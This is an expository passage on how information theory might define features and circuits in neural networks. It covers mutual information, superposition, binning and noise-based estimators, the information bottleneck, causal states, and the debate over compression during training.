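# Information-theoretic definitions of features and their interactions in neural networks

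## What are features and circuits, and how could information theory define them?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. Most of their explanations are in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents and computes with, such as the language of a sentence. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Neither term has an agreed formal definition. One possible source of definitions is information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable helps in predicting another.

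### Layers, neurons and attention heads

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers, called *activations*, are the input to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, but the activations change with every input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations, together with the weighted sum used to compute its value. The whole list is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons.

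Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe these lists as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which the parts of every layer add their results. An attention head compares the token at one position with tokens at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds to the stream a mixture of the activations at those positions in those proportions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of two rounds of weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them, and it treats each position separately. After ℓ layers the stream is

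h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σₖ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) encodes the tokens themselves. The stream is a running total, so researchers can single out what one component contributed to it. A neuron, a direction, a head and an entire layer all have an activity that one can treat as a variable, taking different values on different inputs. The neutral word for any of them is *unit*.

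### What the word "feature" refers to

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify four ways researchers use the word "feature". In early work, a feature was a single neuron. In other work, it is a direction in activation space, chosen so that the activation's component along it rises and falls with some property of the input. In what they say is now the dominant use, a feature is an entry in a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. In work on circuits, it is a node of a circuit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a more ambitious view that many researchers hold informally, that features are the variables of an algorithm the network runs and the activations store their values.

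The definitions disagree about what counts as a feature. Joshi and colleagues themselves call any subspace of a representation a feature, and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. Barez and colleagues define a feature of a concept as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. A plane picked at random through activation space is therefore a feature under the first definition but is unlikely to be one under the second.

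Part of the trouble is that "feature" is ambiguous. It sometimes means something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) borrows terms from philosophy to distinguish the two, calling the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Using *unit* for the vehicle and *feature* for the content removes the ambiguity, but leaves the hard question of what relation must hold between a unit and a property for the network to represent the property in that unit.

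Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of features or circuits. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues wrote in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability lacks a theoretical framework for formally defining features. A year later, Simon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, listed this problem among ten open directions for a theory of deep learning. They added that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", though they pointed to a causal proposal by Geiger and colleagues (2025).

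Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They argue that interpretability researchers should judge a decomposition by the explanation, prediction and control it supports, much as biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. If they are right, we shouldn't expect a definition to give a single list of features for each network, but it could still help compare decompositions that researchers propose for different purposes.

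### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest theory, one neuron per feature, fails too often to rely on, because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features, f₁ and f₂, that have to share a single number h. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with a small probability p and otherwise absent (value 0). If h = f₁ − f₂, a positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is.

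The code fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, the same value as when both are absent. With p = 0.01, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs. A decoder can recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), losing a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 1% here. The best linear decoder loses half the variance no matter how rare the features are. So whether two features fit into one dimension depends on the decoder as well as the code.

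Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with one neuron, and rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't overlap. Barez and colleagues also treat superposition as unproven in large language models, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons can arise even with enough neurons for every feature.

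If features do lie along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a constraint that keeps most coefficients at zero on any one input. The coefficients are called *latents*, and researchers try to name each one by looking at the inputs on which it is active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the result an approximate decomposition and notes that there is no precise account of what a complete set of features would be.

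There are two reasons to be cautious about defining features as an autoencoder's latents. Williams and colleagues point out that the number and fineness of the latents depend on settings the experimenter chose, so one latent in a small dictionary may become several in a larger one. Shi and colleagues report a more troubling result from Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in which autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training has found anything in particular.

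### Circuits

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour. The graph's nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. One well-known circuit, the induction circuit, joins two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The later head uses those records to find which token followed the current one the last time it occurred, and raises the probability that the same token will follow again.

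Some studies look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces a capability across a whole dataset. Others trace how features combine to produce the output for a single prompt. These single-prompt studies usually get their features from sparse autoencoders or similar tools, so doubts about what those tools find also apply to the studies' results.

The circuit that a search finds can also depend on the researcher's choices. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a researcher typically specifies a concept with a dataset, represents the model as a graph, and extracts a sparse subgraph whose components are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. The paper warns that a different dataset for the same concept can yield a different circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the result is also sensitive to the performance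 metric and the threshold for keeping an edge, and avoids part of the problem by assigning each edge a real number instead of either keeping or removing it. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), most current search algorithms are heuristic or approximate and provide no rigorous guarantee that the circuit is faithful to the network.

Even in a faithful subgraph, an edge shows only that one unit affects another. When two units feed a third, the edges do not show whether the two duplicate each other or each supply half of something that neither has alone. These mechanisms respond differently when a researcher removes one of the units.

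### Entropy, mutual information and the XOR example

Information theory starts from a measure of uncertainty, *entropy*. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, and a variable that never changes has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows X. *Mutual information* is the difference that knowing X makes:

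I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σₓ,ᵧ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

It is the same in both directions, it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. If one already knows a third variable Z, the further reduction that X brings is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

In work on neural networks, X is usually the activity of a unit, and Y is a *target*, which can be a label, a concept or the network's own output. The probabilities describe how often each combination of values occurs over some set of inputs, so every figure in bits depends on that set.

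A theorem called the *data processing inequality* limits how information can move through a network. If W depends on X only through Z, so that the three form a chain X → Z → W, then

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z).

By the data processing inequality, no computation on a variable Z alone can add to the information Z holds about another variable X. An image classifier computes each layer from the one before, starting with the pixels, so its last layer holds no more information about the image's label than the pixels do, even though the label is far easier to read off the last layer. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the residual stream at all positions taken together. The stream at a single position can gain information about a target from one layer to the next, because attention heads bring it in from other positions.

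Measuring one unit at a time can miss all the information that a pair carries together. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are two fair coin tosses and Y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they agree. Y has an entropy of 1 bit. Given X₁ alone, 0 and 1 are still equally likely, so H(Y|X₁) = 1 and I(X₁;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of X₂. Both coins together determine Y exactly, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. At the opposite extreme, both units are exact copies of a fair bit Y.

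| Relation of the units to Y | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | I(X₁;Y given X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the XOR of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both units are copies of Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair carries 1 bit about the target in both rows. A researcher who screened neurons one at a time would discard both XOR units and count the same bit twice in the copies. Conditional mutual information distinguishes the two cases, at least in examples as pure as these.

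### Why these quantities appeal, and four tests for a definition

Information-theoretic definitions are attractive because they are general. Their formulas contain only probabilities, so they apply without change to neurons, directions, autoencoder latents and attention heads, all of which researchers have called features. They also measure dependence of any shape, including nonlinear dependence. In the earlier example, two features share the number h = f₁ − f₂, with p = 0.01. The first feature has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and knowing h removes 0.079 bits of it, or about 98%. The best linear decoder recovers only half of the feature's variance from h.

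The drawback of this generality is that mutual information measured over a whole layer doesn't depend on the choice of axes, which is a large part of what researchers are arguing about. Suppose the two features in the rotated-neuron example are independent fair bits. Before the rotation, the first neuron carries 1 bit about the first feature and nothing about the second. Afterwards, each neuron carries half a bit about each feature. The layer as a whole carries 2 bits throughout, because a reversible change of coordinates never alters mutual information. Simon and colleagues have a related reservation about the wider programme of explaining learning as compression. They find it insightful and likely to hold in some form, but not yet concrete enough to act on.

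Four proposals try to turn these ideas into definitions. The simplest uses the mutual information between a unit and a target. The *information bottleneck* trades off compressing the input against keeping information about a target. *Usable information* counts only what predictors from a specified family can extract. *Partial information decomposition* (PID) divides the information that several units carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Its extreme cases are the copies, where all the information is redundant, and the XOR pair, where all of it is synergistic.

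Each of them has to face the same four questions.

1. Does it pick out units? A measure that scores whatever neurons or directions a researcher hands it may be useful, but it leaves open which ones to hand it.

2. Does it track what the network uses? Joshi and colleagues take the case of a model that refuses some requests. If the activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not follow that the layer computes refusal, since some other concept, present in earlier layers, could affect both. Evidence of use normally comes from an *intervention*, in which the researcher sets a unit to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream.

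3. Does it separate kinds of interaction? A definition of a circuit should distinguish units that duplicate each other from units that work only in combination, including in the mixed cases that fill real networks.

4. Can anyone measure it? The formulas need the joint distribution of the activations and the target. For a layer with thousands of neurons nobody knows that distribution, and researchers have to estimate the answer from a finite sample of inputs.

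## What does mutual information say about a neuron?

Under the simplest information-theoretic definition of a feature, a neuron represents a concept to the extent that the two share mutual information. Their mutual information is at most the entropy of the concept, and it reaches that maximum only if the neuron's activation determines, for every input, whether the concept is present.

### A worked example

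Suppose a concept, such as the mention of a city, is present in 10% of inputs. A certain neuron fires on 80% of those inputs and on 5% of the rest, where "fires" means that its activation exceeds some threshold. The four combinations then occur in these proportions:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Concept absent | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
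| Total | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1.000 |

When the neuron fires, the concept is present 64% of the time (0.080/0.125). When it is silent, the concept is present 2.3% of the time. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is p, the mutual information between the concept C and the neuron U is

I(C;U) = h(0.1) − [0.125 × h(0.64) + 0.875 × h(0.023)] = 0.469 − [0.125 × 0.943 + 0.875 × 0.157] ≈ 0.21 bits.

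The neuron therefore supplies about 0.21 of the concept's 0.47 bits, or 46%. This figure is an average over inputs where the neuron fires and inputs where it doesn't. When the neuron fires, an observer becomes less certain whether the concept is present, because its probability rises from 10% to 64%, which is closer to even odds.

The score doesn't show whether the neuron fires more or less often when the input mentions a city. A neuron that fired on 20% of the city inputs and 95% of the others would also get 0.21 bits. The score also depends on the mix of inputs. If half of them mentioned a city, the same response rates would give 0.48 bits. Nor does it depend on why the neuron fires on 5% of the inputs that don't mention a city. Those firings could be random, or they could all be responses to a second concept, so a noisy neuron and a polysemantic one can get the same score.

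A researcher also has to bring a list of candidate concepts from elsewhere, because the score doesn't indicate which ones to try. For any neuron, the yes-or-no concept that shares the most information with it is "whatever makes the neuron fire" (0.54 bits for this neuron), which explains nothing.

### Why the exact value is infinite or constant

The example reduced the neuron's activation to two values. Real activations are numbers with many decimal places, and using their full precision changes the result drastically.

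A trained network is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. If X is the input and T is a layer's activations, then nothing about T is uncertain once X is known. So H(T|X) = 0, and

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

If a dataset has N equally likely inputs and no two of them produce exactly the same activations, T has N possible values, each with probability 1/N, and its entropy is log₂ N. For 4,096 inputs, that is 12 bits. The calculation doesn't use the weights, so as long as the activations stay distinct, the entropy is 12 bits at every layer, both before and throughout training.

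The same is true for a label Y. Activations that identify the input also identify everything the input determines, so Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, conclude that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) for any Y, regardless of the weights. If the text of an input determines whether it mentions a city, the layer carries all 0.47 bits of information about that concept.

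A single neuron can carry all the information in its input. Suppose each input is a string of 12 binary digits, and the neuron's weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to 1/4,096. Each input then has a different weighted sum, just as each 12-digit binary fraction has a different value. The activation function tanh keeps the sums distinct because it always rises, so the neuron carries 12 bits about the input. Random weights also work, because two inputs share a sum only if some combination of the weights equals exactly zero, which has probability zero. By the proposed definition, then, an untrained neuron with random weights fully represents every concept that the 12 digits determine.

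ReLU is a partial exception because it turns all negative sums into zero. If half of the 4,096 inputs give a neuron a negative sum and the rest give distinct positive ones, the neuron carries 6.5 bits. But a whole layer's output is the same for two inputs only if every neuron in it gives them the same value, which is unlikely in a wide layer.

When inputs are continuous, the mutual information between the input and a neuron is usually infinite. The general definition of mutual information, used in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019), divides the range of each variable into a finite number of cells, calculates the information between the cells, and takes the upper limit over all such divisions. If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the neuron copies it, k equal cells give log₂ k bits. Nothing limits k, so the information is infinite. *Learning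 Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves a more general result. If the input distribution has a continuous part with a well-behaved density, and the activation function is tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them), the information between the input and any layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights.

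This also applies to large language models, which almost never merge different inputs, although attention and normalisation can in principle do so. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different activations at the position of the last token. The theorem covers the usual text-generating transformers with smooth activation functions, random initial weights and any finite number of gradient-descent steps. The paper also compares 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models, and reports no two prompts with the same activations at any layer. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, against a threshold of 0.000001 for counting two prompts as the same. There were also no matches after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, though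 the activations could still take many values.

Nikolaou and colleagues also rebuilt prompts from activations. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activations, and it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error. It needs the activations at every position, although the theorem implies that those at the last position are enough to determine the prompt. The theorem covers every prompt up to the model's maximum length, so the constant value of mutual information does not depend on the dataset being small.

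### Three ways to get an informative number

Researchers have three main ways to make the mutual information vary with the weights. All three prevent an observer from using arbitrarily small differences between activations.

**Binning** takes the least computation. It divides each neuron's range of recorded activations into intervals and keeps only the number of the interval each activation falls in. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used 30 bins per neuron in work that set off a dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) point out in *Information Bottleneck* that d neurons with m bins each have at most mᵈ combined values, so the binned information cannot exceed d log₂ m. A single neuron with 30 bins can therefore have at most 4.9 bits of binned information, even if its unbinned activation carries 12 bits.

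The result depends heavily on the width of the bins. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation on a small network with 4,096 inputs. As they narrowed the bins, the curves for all the layers flattened out towards 12 bits. In a wider network that classified handwritten digits, the figure for each layer stayed close to 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images, throughout training, even with only two bins per neuron. The figures for individual neurons in one layer of that network did fall gradually, so binning can be informative about single neurons even when it is useless for the layer as a whole.

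Goldfeld and colleagues argue that binning measures clustering. The entropy of the binned activations is low when the activations of many inputs fall in a few bins, and high when they spread out. Clustering is worth measuring, but it is not the mutual information between the input and the activations the network computes with. As a result, binned estimates can violate the data processing inequality. Suppose two equally likely inputs give a neuron activations of 0.01 and 0.02, which fall in the same bin, and the next layer multiplies them by 50. They become 0.5 and 1, which can fall in different bins. If they do, the binned information rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the second layer's only input is the first layer's output.

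**Noise.** Goldfeld and colleagues instead added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron and trained the network with it. Later layers receive the noisy values, so the limit on distinguishing small differences is part of the network. Mutual information is then finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality. A little noise barely affected accuracy. On handwritten digits, the deterministic network made 50 errors on average, compared with 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 2,200 when it was 0.5.

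They illustrate this measure with one tanh neuron that learns to separate the first three of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, from the last. At the start, the weight is zero, so all four outputs coincide and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and, with noise of 0.01, become distinguishable, which allows at most 2 bits. Later, the first three outputs converge at the flat end of the tanh curve. Once they merge completely, the output distinguishes only the last input from the other three, and the information is 0.81 bits. With much larger noise, the first three are never distinguishable, so the information rises as the two classes separate and never falls. Whether the neuron loses information during training therefore depends on how much noise the experimenter chose. The 2023 paper *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* makes a related point about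 continuous inputs, concluding that the estimates give a geometric picture even in networks with added noise.

**Quantised training.** Lorenzen and colleagues rounded each activation to one of a small number of levels during training, before passing it to the next layer. With 2ᵏ levels, each neuron passes on at most k bits. One small network had only 4,096 possible inputs, so they could count how often each combination of levels occurred across all of them and calculate the information exactly. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses very coarse activations for the same reason. In both cases the result is the mutual information of the network itself, which is not true when activations are binned only after training.

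Quantised training gives a well-defined answer for networks built that way, but most people want to understand other networks. Applying it to an existing language model would mean training a different model. Ordinary networks already have a finite number of levels, up to 2³² for a 32-bit number, but Lorenzen and colleagues expect that to be too many for the information to fall noticeably. Even at low precision, they found that networks with many neurons per layer lost no information.

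All three methods need a *resolution*, a size below which differences between activations don't count. It can be the width of a bin, the amount of noise or the spacing of the levels, and the definition of mutual information doesn't specify it. The worked example also had a resolution, since it divided the neuron's activations into two bins, firing and not firing. A different threshold for firing would generally give a number other than 0.21 bits.

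### Re-encoding leaves mutual information unchanged

Even if everyone agreed on a resolution, mutual information would still miss much of what layers do. Rotating the two neurons in the earlier example left the layer's total at 2 bits, and the same holds for any reversible functions φ and ψ, linear or not:

I(φ(X);ψ(Y)) = I(X;Y).

This follows from the data processing inequality, since neither computing φ(X) from X nor computing X back from φ(X) can add information about Y.

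A layer could encode a whole number from 0 to 7, with all values equally likely, in two ways. In the first encoding, a single neuron's activation equals the number. In the second, one neuron is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, and another neuron holds half the number, rounded down. Each encoding can be computed from the other, and both carry exactly 1 bit about the concept "odd". A threshold on the first neuron of the second encoding recovers the whole bit, but the best single threshold in the first encoding recovers only 0.14 bits, because odd and even numbers alternate along the scale. Most researchers would say that only the second encoding has a feature for oddness, but mutual information over the whole layer is the same for both.

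Amjad and Geiger make the same complaint about classifiers. They want a layer to keep information about the class, discard the rest, allow a simple decision rule, and withstand small disturbances. Mutual information can express only the first two aims, because a reversible function can complicate the rule, or push the classes so close together that a small disturbance confuses them, without losing any information. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, cites networks that perform well on standard benchmarks even though every layer is reversible and so carries the same information about the input. Their later layers must therefore contribute by changing the form of that information. Ehrlich and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about networks in general, that a layer has to make information accessible to later layers as well as pass it on.

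Fixing a resolution makes the measured information sensitive to re-encoding, but often to changes that don't affect the network's outputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 8 and its outgoing weights are divided by 8, the network computes the same outputs, because ReLU(8z) = 8 ReLU(z). But with bins of width 0.25, the neuron's information about the input rises from 2 bits to 5. Adding noise of a fixed size to the recorded activations makes the measurement depend on scale in a similar way. For ReLU networks, Saxe and colleagues (2018) set the upper end of the bins at the largest activation they observed, which removes the dependence on scale but allows one extreme activation to widen every bin.

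## Is a feature the part of the input that an information bottleneck keeps?

Most of what an input contains is irrelevant to any one task. A spam filter may need to detect whether an email asks for money, but it can ignore the font. The *information bottleneck* is a method for finding the shortest description of an input that still predicts a chosen target. It suggests that a network's features are the distinctions between inputs that the network keeps because they help predict the target.

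### The objective and a worked example

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from an input X and a target Y with a known joint distribution. They look for a compressed description T, which depends only on X but may include some randomness, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the input. The second contains the number of bits T has about the target, which can't exceed I(X;Y). β sets the trade-off between them, so an extra bit about the input is worth keeping only if it adds at least 1/β bits about the target. At β = 0, the best description has the same value for every input. As β grows, T keeps finer distinctions between inputs.

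Suppose emails have one of four subject lines, A to D, each equally common. The proportion that are spam is 90% for both A and B, 30% for C and 10% for D. The subject line has an entropy of 2 bits and carries 0.421 bits about whether the email is spam. The table compares four possible descriptions. The last three columns give the value of the objective, and lower is better.

| Groups of subject lines | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 50 |
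|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B; C and D | 1 | 0.397 | 0.60 | −0.99 | −18.87 |
| A and B; C; D | 1.5 | 0.421 | 1.08 | −0.60 | −19.54 |
| All four separate | 2 | 0.421 | 1.58 | −0.10 | −19.04 |

Merging A and B saves half a bit and loses no information about the target, so separating them is never worthwhile. Merging C and D also saves half a bit but loses 0.023 bits about the target, so keeping them apart is worthwhile only when β is above about 21. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that randomised descriptions can do better than any fixed grouping. In this example, randomised descriptions start to do better than a single group at a β of about 2, and fixed groupings at about 2.5.

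Tishby and colleagues prove that the best description assigns input x to the value t with probability

p(t|x) = [p(t)/Z(x,β)] exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵧ p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/p(y|t)], which measures how badly the target probabilities for the value t approximate those for the input x. The input enters the formula only through p(y|x), so A and B get identical treatment at every β. The formula is circular, because p(y|t) depends on the assignment itself. In practice an algorithm starts from a guess and updates each distribution in turn until they stop changing, though it may settle on a solution that is only locally the best.

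Earlier theories of lossy compression started from a distortion function, a rule for how bad each error is. Tishby and colleagues object that choosing this rule already amounts to choosing the features. In the bottleneck, the target determines the features. For a speech recording, the transcript and the speaker's identity are both reasonable targets, and they pick out different aspects of the sound, so on this view a recording has features only relative to a target.

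### Minimal sufficient statistics

A description T is a *sufficient statistic* if it keeps all the information the input X contains about the target Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is always a sufficient statistic. A *minimal* sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so it is the coarsest. In the spam example, it is the grouping in the third row of the table.

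Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, give a general method that puts two inputs in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for the target. The bottleneck should produce these groups as β becomes very large. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had already proposed the same construction in his work on causation and explanation.

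One advantage of defining features by these groups is that the target determines which distinctions count, whereas measuring the mutual information between a neuron and a concept requires a list of candidate concepts from elsewhere. But the groups depend only on the data, so they describe what an ideal network would keep. If a real spam filter relies on an irrelevant font, the filter represents the font and computes with it, even though the minimal sufficient statistic excludes it. A definition of a network's features therefore has to refer to the distinctions the network actually keeps, and the ideal grouping is useful only if trained networks come close to it.

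Grouping only inputs with exactly the same label probabilities may also merge almost nothing, because hardly any two inputs in real data match exactly. The bottleneck avoids this by allowing a small loss of information about the target, at a rate set by β. Shalizi and Crutchfield consider β an ad hoc choice. They accept it for practical data compression but prefer the exact groups for describing the structure of a natural process.

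If X and Y are lists of numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution, the bottleneck's solution is a ranked list of directions. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the best T then consists of weighted sums of the inputs plus noise. Each weighted sum has a number λ, the fraction of its variance that remains once Y is known, and it enters T only when β exceeds 1/(1 − λ). If the values of λ are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the four directions enter at about β = 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10. This comes close to identifying features, but it relies on the Gaussian assumption. They say that solving the problem for complicated distributions seems impossible, even numerically.

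### Causal states and the future of a sequence

A language model predicts how a text continues, so the natural target is the future. With this target, Shalizi and Crutchfield's grouping puts two histories in the same *causal state* if each possible future has the same probability after both.

For example, suppose a source repeatedly emits two fair coin tosses followed by their XOR, and an observer knows where in the cycle it is. After the first toss, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first toss was. A bottleneck with only the next symbol as its target therefore merges the histories 0 and 1. But the symbol after that depends on both tosses, so a bottleneck with the whole future as its target keeps these histories separate. After the second toss, it merges 00 with 11 because both are followed by a 0, and 01 with 10 because both are followed by a 1. After the XOR symbol,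 it merges all histories. The source therefore has five causal states.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in small transformers they trained on sequences from simple random sources, including one with the XOR pattern. An observer who can't see a source's internal state can still assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities after every symbol. They found that a linear function of the activations closely reproduced these probabilities. The activations also separated histories that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. In a 2025 follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues studied how attention produces these patterns and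 concluded that a single attention layer carries out a restricted version of the ideal update, which later layers refine.

These results are the best match so far between the distinctions a predictor should keep in theory and those found in a transformer. The researchers could check the match because they had written the sources and knew the right states in advance, but nobody has a list of the causal states of English. Also, recovering the states with a linear readout doesn't show that the network uses them.

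### Do networks compress their inputs during training?

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that trained networks approach the bottleneck's ideal even though they aren't explicitly trained to. To test this, researchers plot each layer as a point on the *information plane*, with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other, and follow the points through training. Researchers argued heatedly over the results for several years.

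Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used small tanh networks whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The data were all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, which stood for points on a sphere. The label depended on a property that stays the same when the sphere rotates. Grouping the patterns that are rotations of each other gives 64 groups, so an ideal description needs at most 6 bits instead of 12.

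They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and measured the binned information in each layer. The layers gained information about the label over the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the following thousands of passes. During this second phase, the layers mostly kept or gained label information when the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but lost much of it when they trained on only 5%.

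Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random samples of the data. Once the error is small, the updates are mostly noise, and they argued that this noise erases information that isn't needed to predict the label. They also reported that the trained layers lay very close to the theoretical optimum, with deeper layers matching smaller values of β. They wrote that compression could explain why deep learning works so well if their findings held generally.

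#### The challenge from ReLU networks

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and found no compression in the ReLU layers. They saw the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a different method of estimating information.

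A model with a single hidden neuron shows why the activation function matters. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight, then applies tanh. When the weight is small, the outputs bunch together near zero and fall in few bins. A larger weight spreads them out, and the binned information rises. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the outputs fill only two bins and the information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows, and the information keeps rising. Since training usually increases the weights, tanh networks appear to compress their input.

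Saxe and colleagues also tested whether sampling noise causes compression and whether compression improves generalisation, meaning performance on new inputs. Networks compressed about as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes the sampling noise. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed without generalising well.

One of their experiments is more favourable to a bottleneck definition of features. They trained networks on inputs with a relevant part and an irrelevant part. The hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part even when their total information about the input rose, and this happened while the networks were learning the task, not in a separate phase. A definition based on what a network keeps requires this selectivity, but it doesn't require the total information to fall.

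According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. They offered a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two further estimators and still found no compression phase. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found compression without saturating activation functions, though the amount varied greatly with the starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) replaced binning with decoding models and argued that modern image networks do compress. Lorenzen and colleagues counted six studies that had observed compression, six that had not, and nine with mixed results.

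#### Clustering and exact measurements

Part of the explanation is that neither side measured the mutual information of the networks themselves, which is infinite or constant when a network is deterministic. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the original experiment in networks with built-in noise, where mutual information can change. In a tanh network that classified 97% of test inputs correctly, the information in the fifth layer rose, then began to fall after about 80 passes through the data. Plots of that layer's three neurons showed that it fell because inputs with the same label were gathering into tight clusters, where the noise made them hard to tell apart.

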